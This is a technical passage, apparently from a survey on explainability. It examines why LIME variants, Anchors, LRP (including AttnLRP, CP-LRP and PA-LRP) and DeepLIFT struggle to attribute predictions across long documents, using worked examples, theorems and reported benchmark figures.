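The version without a proxy does about as well as the one with it. Liu and colleagues describe this version inconsistently. In one place they write that it skips the narrowing and perturbs the whole document, but that would make it almost the same as plain LIME, which scored 0. Elsewhere they mention a comparison in which the target model does the narrowing itself, which fits the results much better. If so, the improvement comes from the narrowing, and the proxy only reduces the computation needed.

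The zeros are harder to interpret. With 1,000 copies and thousands of word positions, the variance formula predicts a very noisy explanation, but not that LIME would miss a word that decides the answer on its own. About 500 copies would contain such a word and 500 wouldn't. A simple comparison of the two groups has an error of at most about 3 points, so an effect of 50 points would be obvious.

A shortage of samples alone explains the proxy's result even less well. For a contract of 6,000 words, 10,000 copies are enough for a unique fit, with a typical error of about 0.3 points at a scatter of 10, but the score was still 0. The proxy may have relied on different words from the target model. Or no single word may have mattered much in copies with half the words missing, because the proxy's prediction depended on several words together or any one of several was enough. In either case, more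 copies of the same kind wouldn't have helped much.

An exact zero in every cell is also suspicious, because deleting even 100 random words should change the probability slightly in some documents. Liu and colleagues call the scores "negligible", so they may have rounded them. Small effects would also have disappeared if they recorded only the model's yes-or-no answer, or if its probabilities were very close to 1. Another flaw of deletion tests is that a contract full of gaps is unlike the texts a model normally reads.

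Yes/no questions make the contrast sharper, because a confident model will probably stay confident until most of the evidence is gone. An explanation that finds half of the evidence can then score almost as badly as one that finds none, while one that finds all of it scores very well. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that plain LIME's ranking contained no information, since the important words could have been ranked 101st to 200th.

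The comparison also gave plain LIME only a fifth of its default number of copies. A fairer test would include LIME with 5,000 or more copies, LIME with LASSO, and LIME on whole sentences. It would also compare the words Focus-LIME picked with random words from the region it selected. When Liu and colleagues deleted the top 100 words from the contracts, GPT-4o's probability fell by 75 points on average, but deleting almost any 100 words from the right paragraph might lower it nearly as much. Deleting the top ten words, which is a better test of whether the method can pick out individual words, lowered the probability by 22 points.

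Liu and colleagues also compared the explanations with the passages that legal experts had marked as evidence. Focus-LIME recovered 65% of the marked words when it could select 1.5 times as many words as the experts had marked, and 91% when it could select twice as many. This shows that the first phase usually finds the right part of the contract. It is weaker evidence that the word scores are accurate, because if the selected region was only about twice as long as the marked passage, even random scores inside it would recover most of the passage.

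In another experiment, on film reviews averaging 228 words, Liu and colleagues fixed the least important words one by one and chose the stage whose explanation had the best AOPC. That explanation was 11.4% better than the original on average, and 32.2% better for the top ten words. But the original was one of the stages they could choose from, so the best stage could never be worse. Some of the improvement may come from picking the best of many noisy results.

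Narrowing can also fail in ways that this evaluation may not show. If the proxy discards a paragraph that the target model uses, the second phase never scores that paragraph. Text outside the selected region also stays in place, even if it repeats a fact from inside the region. If an appendix to the contract also names Illinois law, the model can still use that mention whatever Focus-LIME deletes from the selected clause, and every word in the clause may get a score near zero. A governing-law clause usually appears only once, so it is a favourable case for the method.

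## Anchors: rules that become empty or endless

Anchors looks for a short rule instead of fitting a regression, so it avoids LIME's problem of having more words to score than copies to learn from. But in a long document it has thousands of words to try at every step, and it often returns either a rule with no words or one too long to use.

### Precision and coverage

Let x be the document, f(x) the model's prediction, A a set of words from x, and z a randomly altered copy of x. Ribeiro and colleagues define

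precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x) if z keeps every word in A

coverage(A) = probability that z keeps every word in A.

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. Nobody can calculate the precision exactly for a large model, so the method estimates it from samples and requires only that it reach 0.95 with probability 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05 in the original experiments.

Both quantities depend on how the method alters the copies. The 2018 paper describes swapping words for similar ones, but Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, point out that the official software doesn't offer this. By default it replaces words with the placeholder "UNK". They proved that its sampling is equivalent to masking each word outside the rule with probability 1/2. Unlike LIME, Anchors masks each occurrence of a word independently. A rule of k words therefore has a coverage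 of 2⁻ᵏ, so favoring wide coverage means favoring short rules. Users can also let BERT fill the gaps, but in a test on restaurant reviews this was ten times slower and gave longer anchors.

### The search

The search starts with the empty rule, which fixes no words, and adds one word at a time. At every step, each remaining word gives one candidate rule, and the search has to compare the precision of all these candidates.

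Most candidates are poor, so estimating every precision equally well would waste tests. Anchors uses KL-LUCB, a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. KL-LUCB keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound for each candidate's precision. In every round it takes the current leader with the lowest lower bound and the non-leader with the highest upper bound, tests more copies of both and updates their bounds. It stops when the gap between these two bounds is at most 0.1.

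Keeping only one rule at each step would make an early mistake permanent. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the ten best rules and tries adding each remaining word to each one. For a text of 3,000 words, the second step has almost 30,000 candidates.

### How much the bandit saves

Take a 3,000-word text, or about ten pages. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed to estimate one precision to within 0.05 with 95% confidence:

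n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 740.

For 3,000 single-word candidates, that makes 2.2 million runs. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations needs about a third of a second per run, so the first step alone would take nearly nine days of GPU time.

The bandit can reduce this greatly. Suppose the classifier outputs yes whenever a certain word is present, and the word occurs once. Fixing that word gives a precision of 1, and fixing any other word gives 0.5. Alibi, an explanation library from the company Seldon, first tests 100 copies with no word fixed. Each word survives in about half of them, so every candidate starts with about 50 samples. With a beam of one, the default in Alibi's search code, the right word already has the highest estimated precision, and the search needs about two rounds of 200 copies to confirm it. The whole search takes about 500 runs, or three minutes.

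With a beam of ten, the same search takes weeks. The algorithm has to find the ten best candidates, and after the decisive word, 2,999 words tie on precision for the other nine places. The bounds also have to be wide because they must hold for all candidates at once and after every round. By the formula in Alibi's code, each tied candidate needs roughly 1,500 copies before its upper bound is close enough to the leaders. This takes over four million runs, about twice as many as testing every candidate 740 times.

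Ribeiro and colleagues mention that the bandit may need very many samples in "pathological cases", and suggest raising the tolerance or capping the number of samples. In a long document, ties are normal because most words hardly matter. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 would cut the number of samples by about three quarters, but the search could then keep words up to 20 points worse than the best.

### A word that occurs ten times

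Suppose the word that triggers the classifier occurs ten times instead of once. The probability that a copy loses all ten occurrences is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. The empty rule therefore has a precision of 0.999 and qualifies as an anchor. Its coverage is 1, the maximum, so the method returns an explanation with no words in it.

The empty rule satisfies the definition of an anchor and shows that the prediction survives the loss of half the text, but it doesn't identify the single word that decides the prediction. If each occurrence of that word is kept independently with probability 1/2, five occurrences are enough to produce an empty rule, since 1 − 2⁻⁵ is 0.97. With four, the precision is 0.94, just below the threshold.

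Sampling noise can make Anchors return a misleading one-word rule instead of an empty one. At a threshold of 0.95 and a δ of 0.05, Alibi accepts the empty rule after its first 100 copies only if all of them keep the prediction. With ten occurrences, this happens about 90% of the time. Otherwise, usually because one copy changed the prediction, the search moves on to single words. Every word in the document then passes, because even fixing only "the" gives a precision of 0.999. The user gets a rule that looks like a finding, but the word in it is almost arbitrary.

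Lopardo and colleagues proved a more general result about repeated words. They assume that the search checks every non-empty set of words and that the classifier gives a yes-or-no answer based on TF-IDF features. These features multiply each word's count by a factor for how rare the word is in a collection of documents, and they ignore word order. "UNK" is not in the classifier's vocabulary, so masking a word with it is the same as deleting the word.

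If a classifier predicts yes only when a text contains every word on a list, the precision of a rule is the product of 1 − 2⁻ᵐ over the listed words that the rule leaves out, where m is the number of times each word occurs in the text. If no listed word occurs more than four times, the anchor contains the whole list, because leaving out even one word would bring precision below 0.95. If some listed words occur more often, the anchor contains only the rarest ones, as many as it needs to reach a precision of 0.95.

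Lopardo and colleagues checked this with the official software on a classifier that looks for "very" and "good". When the review contained "very" four times, the software usually returned both words. When a fifth "very" was added, the explanation usually omitted the word, although the prediction depended on it as much as before.

Such a rule can mislead. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" only if a contract contains the words "termination", "notice" and "days", and the contract being explained contains them twelve times, eight times and once, respectively. The anchor is "days" alone, with a precision of 0.996. A reader who applies the rule to another contract will expect a "yes" wherever "days" appears, but the classifier will return "no" if the word "termination" is missing.

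Masking a larger share of the words would make empty rules rarer. If a word occurs ten times, the sampler would have to mask about 74% of the words to bring the empty rule's precision below 0.95. Each fixed word would then cut coverage to about a quarter of its previous value instead of half, and the copies would look even less like real text. Masking all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, solves the problem for exact repetitions but not for a fact that the document states in ten different ways.

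### Evidence spread over many words

Lopardo and colleagues also analysed linear classifiers, which add up a weight for every word and say yes if the total is positive. The same assumptions apply, and in addition every word must have a non-zero weight and the rule may contain at most half the document. The precision is then approximately

precision(A) ≈ Φ( [λ₀ + ½ Σ λⱼvⱼ(mⱼ + aⱼ)] / √[¼ Σ λⱼ²vⱼ²(mⱼ − aⱼ)] ).

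Here λⱼ is the weight of word j, vⱼ its rarity factor, mⱼ the number of times it occurs in the document and aⱼ the number of those occurrences in the rule. λ₀ is a constant and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average score of the masked copies, and the denominator measures how much those scores vary.

The proven limit on this approximation's error is too loose to be useful. Even if all words had equal weights and frequencies, the limit would fall below 0.05 only for texts with more than 20,000 distinct words. In simulations, however, the approximation fitted well even for short texts.

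The formula shows how length produces both failures. Suppose S words each count for or against the prediction with equal weight, the supporting words outnumber the opposing ones by g, the constant is zero, and the rule contains a supporting words. Then the formula becomes

precision ≈ Φ( (g + a) / √(S − a) ).

The table gives the shortest rule with a precision of 0.95 in two situations. In the first, 55% of the words support the prediction, however long the text is. In the second, the supporting words always outnumber the others by ten, so longer texts are more evenly balanced.

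| words that count | rule length, 55% in favour | rule length, lead of 10 words | coverage with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 1 in 64 |
| 300 | 0 | 18 | 1 in 262,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 41 | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 3,000 | 0 | 79 | 1 in 600 billion trillion |

At 100 words, a steady majority and a narrow lead are identical, and the rule has a readable length. In longer texts, random masking almost never overturns a steady majority, so the rule soon becomes empty. But it easily overturns a narrow lead, so the rule has to fix dozens of words in place.

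Ribeiro and colleagues call this second problem "overly specific anchors" and recognize that it occurs for predictions near the decision boundary. In their example, a model predicts a person's income with a probability of only 0.57. The anchor contains nine of the person's twelve attributes and hardly applies to anyone else. They suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases. The search always ends, because a rule containing the whole text has a precision of 1, but such a rule explains nothing.

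The search would have trouble finding even the 41-word rule. At the start, fixing one more supporting word raises the precision by only about 1.2 points, while the bandit may stop with any candidate within 10 points of the best. Its guarantee therefore allows it to add words that are irrelevant or count against the prediction, which would make the rule longer still. Coverage doesn't help it choose either, because Alibi estimates coverage from 10,000 copies by default, and a rule of 14 or more words will usually apply to none of them.

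By a further theorem, if a linear classifier's constant isn't too negative, the exhaustive search adds words to the anchor in descending order of weight times rarity, and includes every occurrence of one word before moving on to the next. This is reassuring on a short review, but if the top word occurs 40 times in a report, the rule may have to fix all 40 occurrences before it can include any other word.

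### Measurements on reviews

The theorems don't cover modern language models, which use word order, so it matters how Anchors behaves in practice. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official software on a logistic classifier and compared each anchor with the same number of words ranked highest by their theorem. The overlap, again measured by the Jaccard index, averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews of about 11 words, but only 0.35 for Yelp reviews of about 133 words and 0.32 for IMDB film reviews.

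Much of the disagreement came from easy predictions. Among reviews that the classifier labelled with less than 75% confidence, the overlap rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, a shorter paper by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), explains that several anchors may qualify when a prediction is easy, and that the software then picks one at random. In one test, it returned anchors containing "indie", a word the researchers had given zero weight.

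The same researchers measured running times in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), which introduces a method called FRED. The table shows their results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Stability is the average Jaccard index between explanations from repeated runs on the same review.

| | restaurant reviews | film reviews |
|---|---|---|
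| Anchors, time | 15 seconds | 56 seconds |
| LIME, time | 39 seconds | 67 seconds |
| FRED, time | 36 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Anchors, stability | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| LIME, stability | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| FRED, stability | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Anchors, share of the text in the rule | 13% | 4% |

Anchors' running time averaged 56 seconds but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 115 seconds. LIME's standard deviation was about 9 seconds, because it always uses the same number of copies. Lopardo and colleagues tested the first 100 positive film reviews in order of length, so these may have been much shorter than the average film review of about 230 tokens. A share of 4% would be nine words in a typical review but one in a 25-word review.

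They also masked everything except the anchor, and RoBERTa's confidence in its prediction fell by an average of 46 percentage points for film reviews and 51 for restaurant reviews. An anchor is a sufficient condition only in the sense that it meets the 95% requirement, which applies to copies that still contain about half of the other words. The anchor works together with any evidence in those words, and a reader who sees only the rule won't know how much that evidence contributes.

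None of these experiments used texts of thousands of words, so how Anchors behaves on long documents has to be inferred from the theory and the search algorithm. The exhaustive version quickly became impractical. Lopardo and colleagues' comparison took about half an hour on restaurant reviews and more than 24 hours on Yelp reviews.

### Faster and different rules

The most direct attempt to reduce the computation is *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025). From each search, it stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8. For a similar text, it replaces the words in that rule with the closest words in the new text and continues the search from there. For example, a rule containing "best" for one review can become one containing "nice" for another.

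On short review comments with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, plain Anchors took 513 seconds per comment and MAnchors took 59, using 87% fewer samples. The rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. On news items from the AG News collection, with the smaller model Gemma 2 2B, the time fell from 259 to 89 seconds. Plain Anchors had a coverage of 0.50 there, which is what a one-word rule has when the sampler masks half the words.

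Even 59 seconds is a long time to explain a prediction on one comment. According to Yu and colleagues' formula for the computation Anchors needs, a 3,000-word text takes about 1,000 times as many runs per added word as a 20-word comment, and each run processes about 150 times as much text. Reusing rules could help a company that explains predictions on thousands of contracts based on the same template, but it would be less useful for a single unusual document. It also leaves the definition of an anchor unchanged, so the rules can still be empty or endless.

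FRED does change the definition, looking for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the model's average score by at least 15%. A repeated word no longer meets the condition just because another copy remains in the text. FRED also has a version that replaces words with others of the opposite sentiment, because swapping "great" for "amazing" would hardly affect a review's score. That version wouldn't help with most contract clauses, which express no sentiment.

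On the film reviews, removing the words FRED selected lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 25 points, compared with 23 for the anchors and 22 for LIME. These differences are small relative to the variation between reviews, and FRED removed nearly twice as many words as the other two.

Long documents would cause new problems for FRED. By default it considers sets of up to ten words and makes about 3,000 copies, which gives any set of ten a 95% chance of being entirely absent from at least one copy. On average, about three copies lack the whole set, too few for a reliable estimate. With so many possible sets, some will be missing only from copies that happen to score low for other reasons. The published algorithm also checks every set of each size, and a 3,000-word text has 4.5 million pairs and 4.5 billion triples. If a single decisive word occurs more than twelve times, removing ten occurrences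 leaves at least three, and at least one of those usually survives the masking, so no set of ten words can lower the average score by 15%.

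## LRP: a fixed amount of relevance spread over thousands of tokens

LIME and Anchors work poorly on long documents largely because they need many runs of the model. LRP avoids this problem because it needs only one forward and one backward pass for each output token.

The software has also become faster and more general. Arras and colleagues found that their modified-gradient version of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT, the original AttnLRP library. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that software records during the forward pass, so it can work on many kinds of model. LRP's difficulties on long documents come from how the backward pass divides the relevance.

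### Conservation and the epsilon rule

In the film-review example, LRP used the epsilon rule, which divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The rule is named after ε, the tiny constant in its denominator. It keeps the total relevance the same in every layer, a property called conservation.

Suppose two tokens feed two neurons that have no biases. Neuron A receives 3 from the first token and 2 from the second, so its total is 5. Neuron B receives 2 and −1, so its total is 1. The model's output is twice the sum of the neurons, or 12. A contributes 10 of this and B contributes 2. Leaving ε aside, the first token gets 3/5 of A's relevance and 2/1 of B's, or 6 + 4 = 10. The second gets 4 − 2 = 2. The two scores add up to the model's output of 12. With ε at 0.1 they would add up to 11.6, so programs use a much smaller value.

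Neuron B had only 2 units of relevance, but it passed back 4 and −2. This is possible because conservation fixes only the sum of the scores. In a long document, thousands of positive and negative scores can cancel out, and the total of each group can be far larger in magnitude than the output.

### What attention adds

The weights of a linear layer are the same for every text, but attention computes new weights for each one. The model gives every token a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others to get a matching score for each. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

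o = Σ aᵢvᵢ.

The weight aᵢ and the value vᵢ both depend on the input, so a method needs a rule for dividing the relevance of their product between them. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor as if the other were constant assigns the full relevance to both, which doubles the total.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the simple method of multiplying each input by its gradient breaks conservation in attention and in the normalization layers, which rescale the model's internal numbers to a standard spread. With a variance of 1 and a typical stabilizing constant of 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance survives one normalization layer. The paper's solution is to treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and all its relevance flows through the values.

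Later papers call this version CP-LRP. It gives no relevance to the queries and keys, so it shows which tokens supplied information but not which tokens directed the model to that information. If the heading "Governing law" helps a model find the right clause in a contract, the heading receives no relevance for doing so.

AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, gives half the relevance of each product to the value and half to the attention weight. To pass the second half back through the softmax, it uses the rule

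R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σₖ R(aₖ)),

where xᵢ is the matching score behind the weight aᵢ.

Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 5 and 10. The output is 4 + 2 = 6, and its relevance is also 6. CP-LRP gives the tokens 4 and 2. AttnLRP splits each of these amounts equally, so the values get 2 and 1 and the attention weights get 2 and 1. These weights could come from matching scores of 1.39 and 0. The first score then gets 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55, and the second gets 0. The first result is negative because the first token's value is below the average, so more attention to it would lower the output.

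The relevance now adds up to 3 − 0.55 = 2.45 instead of 6. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing 3.55 to a hidden bias. They point out that a softmax over N zeros still gives every token a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from the input. Enforcing strict conservation can be worse. In their test on a passage about Mount Everest, two older softmax rules that enforce it produced scores that grew to around 10¹⁵ and looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

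### Thin spreading and the ranking

LRP divides the model's output among the tokens. The output doesn't grow with the document, so the average token's share shrinks. An output of 20 gives an average of 1 per token for a 20-token sentence and 0.001 for a 20,000-token contract. Smaller scores alone don't prevent LRP from ranking the tokens, because a ranking depends only on the scores' relative sizes.

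Suppose 20 tokens of the contract contain the evidence and each has 0.5% of the relevance, for a total of 10%. The other 19,980 tokens share the remaining 90%, an average of 0.0045% each. Each evidence token therefore has about 110 times as much relevance as the average background token, and if the background is fairly even, the 20 evidence tokens rank highest.

Ordinary noise wouldn't easily lift background tokens above the evidence. If the background scores followed a bell curve, the highest would be about four standard deviations above the average. For that score to reach the evidence, the standard deviation would have to be about 27 times the average. A few badly misplaced scores disrupt the ranking much more. If just 60 background tokens share half of the background's relevance equally, each has 0.75% of the total, and all 60 rank above the evidence.

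Longer texts are likely to contain more of these outliers. The assumptions behind the table are that every text has 20 evidence tokens, that each has 111 times the relevance of a typical background token, and that one background token in a thousand is an outlier that scores slightly higher than the evidence.

| tokens in the text | evidence's share of the relevance | background tokens ranked above the evidence |
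|---|---|---|
| 512 | 82% | 0 or 1 |
| 4,000 | 36% | 4 |
| 20,000 | 10% | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 1,000 |

A user who looks at the top 40 tokens of the contract finds all the evidence, mixed with 20 irrelevant tokens. In the million-token text, the top 1,000 tokens contain no evidence. Yet a test that measures how much of the evidence is in the top 10% of tokens would give LRP a perfect score in every row.

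Repeating evidence also reduces the relevance each token receives. If the contract states the same fact ten times and the model draws on all ten statements equally, 200 tokens share the 10%. Each then has 11 times the background average instead of 111 times. This is still enough for a good ranking, and here LRP has an advantage over methods that delete words, because it assigns relevance to each statement according to its contribution to the prediction.

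### Where misplaced relevance goes

Some of the relevance that LRP doesn't assign to the evidence goes to tokens with little meaning. The question about the Mount Everest passage was how high the 1922 expedition climbed. CP-LRP put much of the relevance on the marker that opens the text and some on irrelevant words such as "Context" and "attracts", while AttnLRP scored the correct number highest. The opening marker is easy to leave out of a ranking because its position is known. Stray relevance on punctuation, headings and function words is harder to remove because the prediction sometimes depends on these tokens.

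Small leaks can also add up without affecting the ranking. If each of the contract's 2,000 commas and full stops gets 0.01% of the relevance, together they hold 20%, twice as much as the evidence, even though each one has 50 times less relevance than an evidence token. This matters when software adds up the scores of a whole page, because a page with a lot of punctuation then looks more important than it is.

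Errors also build up from layer to layer. Suppose each of 32 layers moves 2% of the evidence's remaining relevance to other tokens. When the backward pass reaches the input, 52% of the relevance is left on the evidence (0.98³²). If the lost part spreads evenly over the contract, the ranking hardly changes. If it all lands on one separator, that token has 18 times as much relevance as any evidence token. A longer text has more places where relevance can collect, although the number of layers stays the same.

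Achtibat and colleagues measured how much the rules matter by replacing those of CP-LRP with their own, one type of layer at a time. They tested Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model that sends each token through a few of its sub-networks, on questions about Wikipedia passages. With the CP-LRP rules, the highest-scored token was part of the correct answer in 50% of cases. The new attention rules raised this to 70%, new rules for the feed-forward layers to 78%, and new rules for choosing sub-networks to 96%. On Flan-T5-XL, which has a simpler design, the figure rose only from about 90% to 94%. A set of rules that works well on one architecture can therefore misplace a lot of relevance on another.

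AttnLRP's own rules also have weaknesses. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that its scores can depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, splitting the relevance equally at each step gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with 3 and 4. Both orders compute the same function, so a faithful explanation shouldn't change. The researchers also trained a small image model with attention but no softmax and ran it in both orders. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.79. In ordinary attention, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so they can't be reordered to make this comparison.

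You et al. also compared LRP with leave-one-out, which deletes each token in turn, using BERT as the classifier. For single sentences from film reviews, leave-one-out had a correlation of 0.52 with CP-LRP and 0.22 with AttnLRP. They attributed much of the difference to the softmax rule. An attention head that weights all tokens equally still gives each one some weight, and LRP spreads relevance over them even if deleting any one would change almost nothing.

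For full film reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25, so CP-LRP lost nearly all of its lead. You et al. suggest this is because longer texts contain more related words. Leave-one-out may also contribute, since it underrates any clue that the review repeats. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in Achtibat et al.'s deletion tests on Llama 2, so which version looks better depends on the test and the model.

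### Relevance that belongs to positions

Attention by itself does not account for the order of the tokens, so models add a positional encoding. BERT and GPT-2 add a vector for each position to the token's embedding at the input. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP rules ignore how the model encodes position. If a token's own numbers account for 3 units of relevance and its position for 1, the earlier methods count only the 3 and lose the other 1, which breaks conservation. Bakish and colleagues measured three image models, in which position accounted for 9% to 22% of the relevance. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token together with its position and adds the two relevances to get the token's score.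 For models that encode position by rotation, it assigns half of the relevance of the rotated queries and keys to the rotations and collects that half separately in each layer.

The proof that earlier LRP rules break conservation covers only positional encodings added at the input. For rotary encodings, Bakish and colleagues argue instead that standard LRP is unfaithful. They construct a two-token model whose output depends only on position, and show that standard LRP gives both tokens a score of zero. But the words have no influence in that model, so zero is arguably the right score for anyone who wants to know which words mattered.

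The experiments measured the error in the model's output as tokens were added or removed in order of relevance. The table shows the results for adding tokens.

| model and task | AttnLRP | position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 8.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word in Wikipedia | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

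PA-LRP reduced the error by 15% for Llama 2 and 39% for TinyLlama. Bakish and colleagues give 51% for TinyLlama, but that figure matches the position-only version. When they removed tokens instead, PA-LRP was slightly worse than AttnLRP on TinyLlama. The position-only version does surprisingly well, given that it ignores the relevance of the words' own content. However, it still gives every token its own score, and the relevance it collects comes from queries and keys, which depend on the words. Its success may therefore partly reflect which tokens the model attended to, as well as their positions.

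On the Wikipedia texts, the improvement was only 3%. Bakish and colleagues attribute this to the texts' length, which they think makes shifts in relevance less critical. The task was different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. If the pattern holds, position-aware rules will improve the ranking only slightly in most long documents. They could still help where order decides the answer, for example when a later amendment overrides an earlier one.

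PA-LRP also drops negative relevance before it adds up a token's final score, so the final scores no longer add up to the model's output, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance. Random positive and negative values also no longer cancel within a token, so every token gets a small positive score. Over 20,000 tokens, these small scores could easily add up to more than the evidence's total score, although the evidence might still rank first.

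### Other ways to decompose the output

Like LRP, ALTI-Logit divides a model's output among its tokens. It tracks what each layer adds to a token's representation and traces the attention layers' contributions back to the input. This takes two forward passes and no backward pass. However, it doesn't trace the feed-forward layers' contributions back to the input, so part of the output isn't assigned to any token.

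Arras and colleagues compared the methods on 29,000 examples of subject-verb agreement, where a model chooses between forms such as "is" and "are". They applied each method to the difference between the model's scores for the two forms and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens the method scored highest.

| | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
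| LRP with constant attention weights | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |
| random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

AttnLRP performed best on Llama and ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2, with similar results for larger versions of both models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. The best method for one model may therefore not be the best for another, and users can seldom check this on a long document because they rarely know which passages the model should have relied on.

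Even in these short inputs, AttnLRP placed only 39% of the positive relevance on the subject for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 13% for random scores. This implies that a subject token received about four times as much relevance as a token outside the subject, far less than the factor of 110 in the contract example. With a factor of four, 20 evidence tokens among 20,000 would hold only about 0.4% of the positive relevance. The comparison is probably too pessimistic, because the other words in a sentence have more to do with its verb than most of a contract has to do with one question.

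### Tests on longer inputs

The Wikipedia passages that Achtibat and colleagues used had between 169 and 4,060 tokens, but the accuracy they report is averaged over all lengths, so it doesn't show whether AttnLRP did worse on the longest passages.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to Mamba, a model built for long sequences. Mamba reads the tokens in order and updates a fixed-size memory instead of using attention, so its computation grows in proportion to the text's length. The settings that control what it keeps and discards depend on the input, which causes the same problem as attention weights. MambaLRP treats these settings as constants. Mamba also has gates, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. A plain gradient method doubles the relevance at each gate, so ten gates in a row would multiply it by about a thousand. MambaLRP halves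 the gradient at each gate, which restores the correct total.

Conserving relevance matters more in Mamba than in models with attention. Attention connects distant tokens directly, but in Mamba LRP has to pass relevance back through the memory one token at a time, so longer texts take more steps. If each step lost 0.01% of the relevance, only 14% would be left after 20,000 steps.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran most of their text experiments on short inputs such as tweets, film-review sentences and brief biographies. They also used MambaLRP to study how well Mamba models handle distant information, including in a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one fact in texts of different lengths. This test is closer to a long document, but a planted fact is an easy case for LRP because it usually occurs once and has little in common with the text around it. In a contract, LRP may have to divide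 the same relevance among a dozen similar clauses.

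## DeepLIFT: differences from a reference that no longer resembles a document

DeepLIFT divides the difference between a document's score and the reference input's score among the document's tokens. This comparison lets it assign importance to repeated evidence that the other methods miss. The comparison is also its main weakness on long documents, because a neutral reference text of 20,000 tokens is unlike anything the model was trained on.

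### Credit where the gradient is zero

In the film-review example, the word scores added up to the gap between the two runs. Shrikumar and colleagues require the same at every neuron t, where C is the contribution of an input and Δt the neuron's change between the runs:

Σ C(xᵢ → t) = Δt.

A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change in its input, m = C / Δx. DeepLIFT combines multipliers as backpropagation combines derivatives, multiplying them along each path from the input to the output and adding up the paths, so one backward pass is enough. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For a function with a single input, the Rescale rule uses the ratio Δy / Δx, which is the slope of the straight line (the secant) between the function's values at the reference and actual inputs, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the slope of the curve at the actual input.

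The two slopes differ most when a neuron has saturated. Shrikumar and colleagues' small network, in which either of two inputs is enough for the maximum output, computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With both inputs on, the sum in the brackets is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. A slight change in either input leaves it at 0, so both gradients are zero. In a reference with both inputs off, the sum is 1 and the ReLU outputs 1. Between the two runs the sum falls by 2 and the ReLU's output by 1, which gives a multiplier of ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and each input gets ½. Together they account for the whole rise in y from 0 to 1.

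### One clause, forty mentions

Suppose a contract mentions Illinois law 40 times and any one mention is enough for the model to answer yes, so the output is min(1, number of mentions). The sum in the brackets now falls from 1 to −39, so the multiplier is 1/40 and each mention gets a contribution of 1/40.

Deleting one mention at a time would give every mention zero. LIME would in practice do the same, because only about one in 550 billion of its copies lacks the other 39 mentions. LRP handles repetition well when a model adds up the statements, but here it would also give every mention zero, because the ReLU outputs zero and the entire score comes from the constant 1.

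Shrikumar and colleagues saw similar sharing in a trained network. They planted up to three copies of a motif, a short pattern that a protein binds to, in 200-letter DNA sequences. When a sequence contained several copies, DeepLIFT divided the credit among them.

The credit is correct, but it is divided among so many mentions of Illinois law that each gets only 1/40. If the word "Chicago" in an address adds 0.1 to the contract's score, it gets 0.1 and ranks first, with four times the credit of any single mention, although the mentions together count for ten times as much as "Chicago". The scores also don't show whether the mentions can replace one another. A model that outputs the number of mentions divided by 40 would also give each one 1/40, but deleting 20 mentions would halve its output and leave the first model's unchanged.

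Choosing a different target sometimes helps. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the number that goes into the final softmax or sigmoid rather than the probability that comes out. If every mention adds 2 to that number, DeepLIFT gives each mention a score of 2, however many there are. This doesn't help if the saturation happens deeper inside the model.

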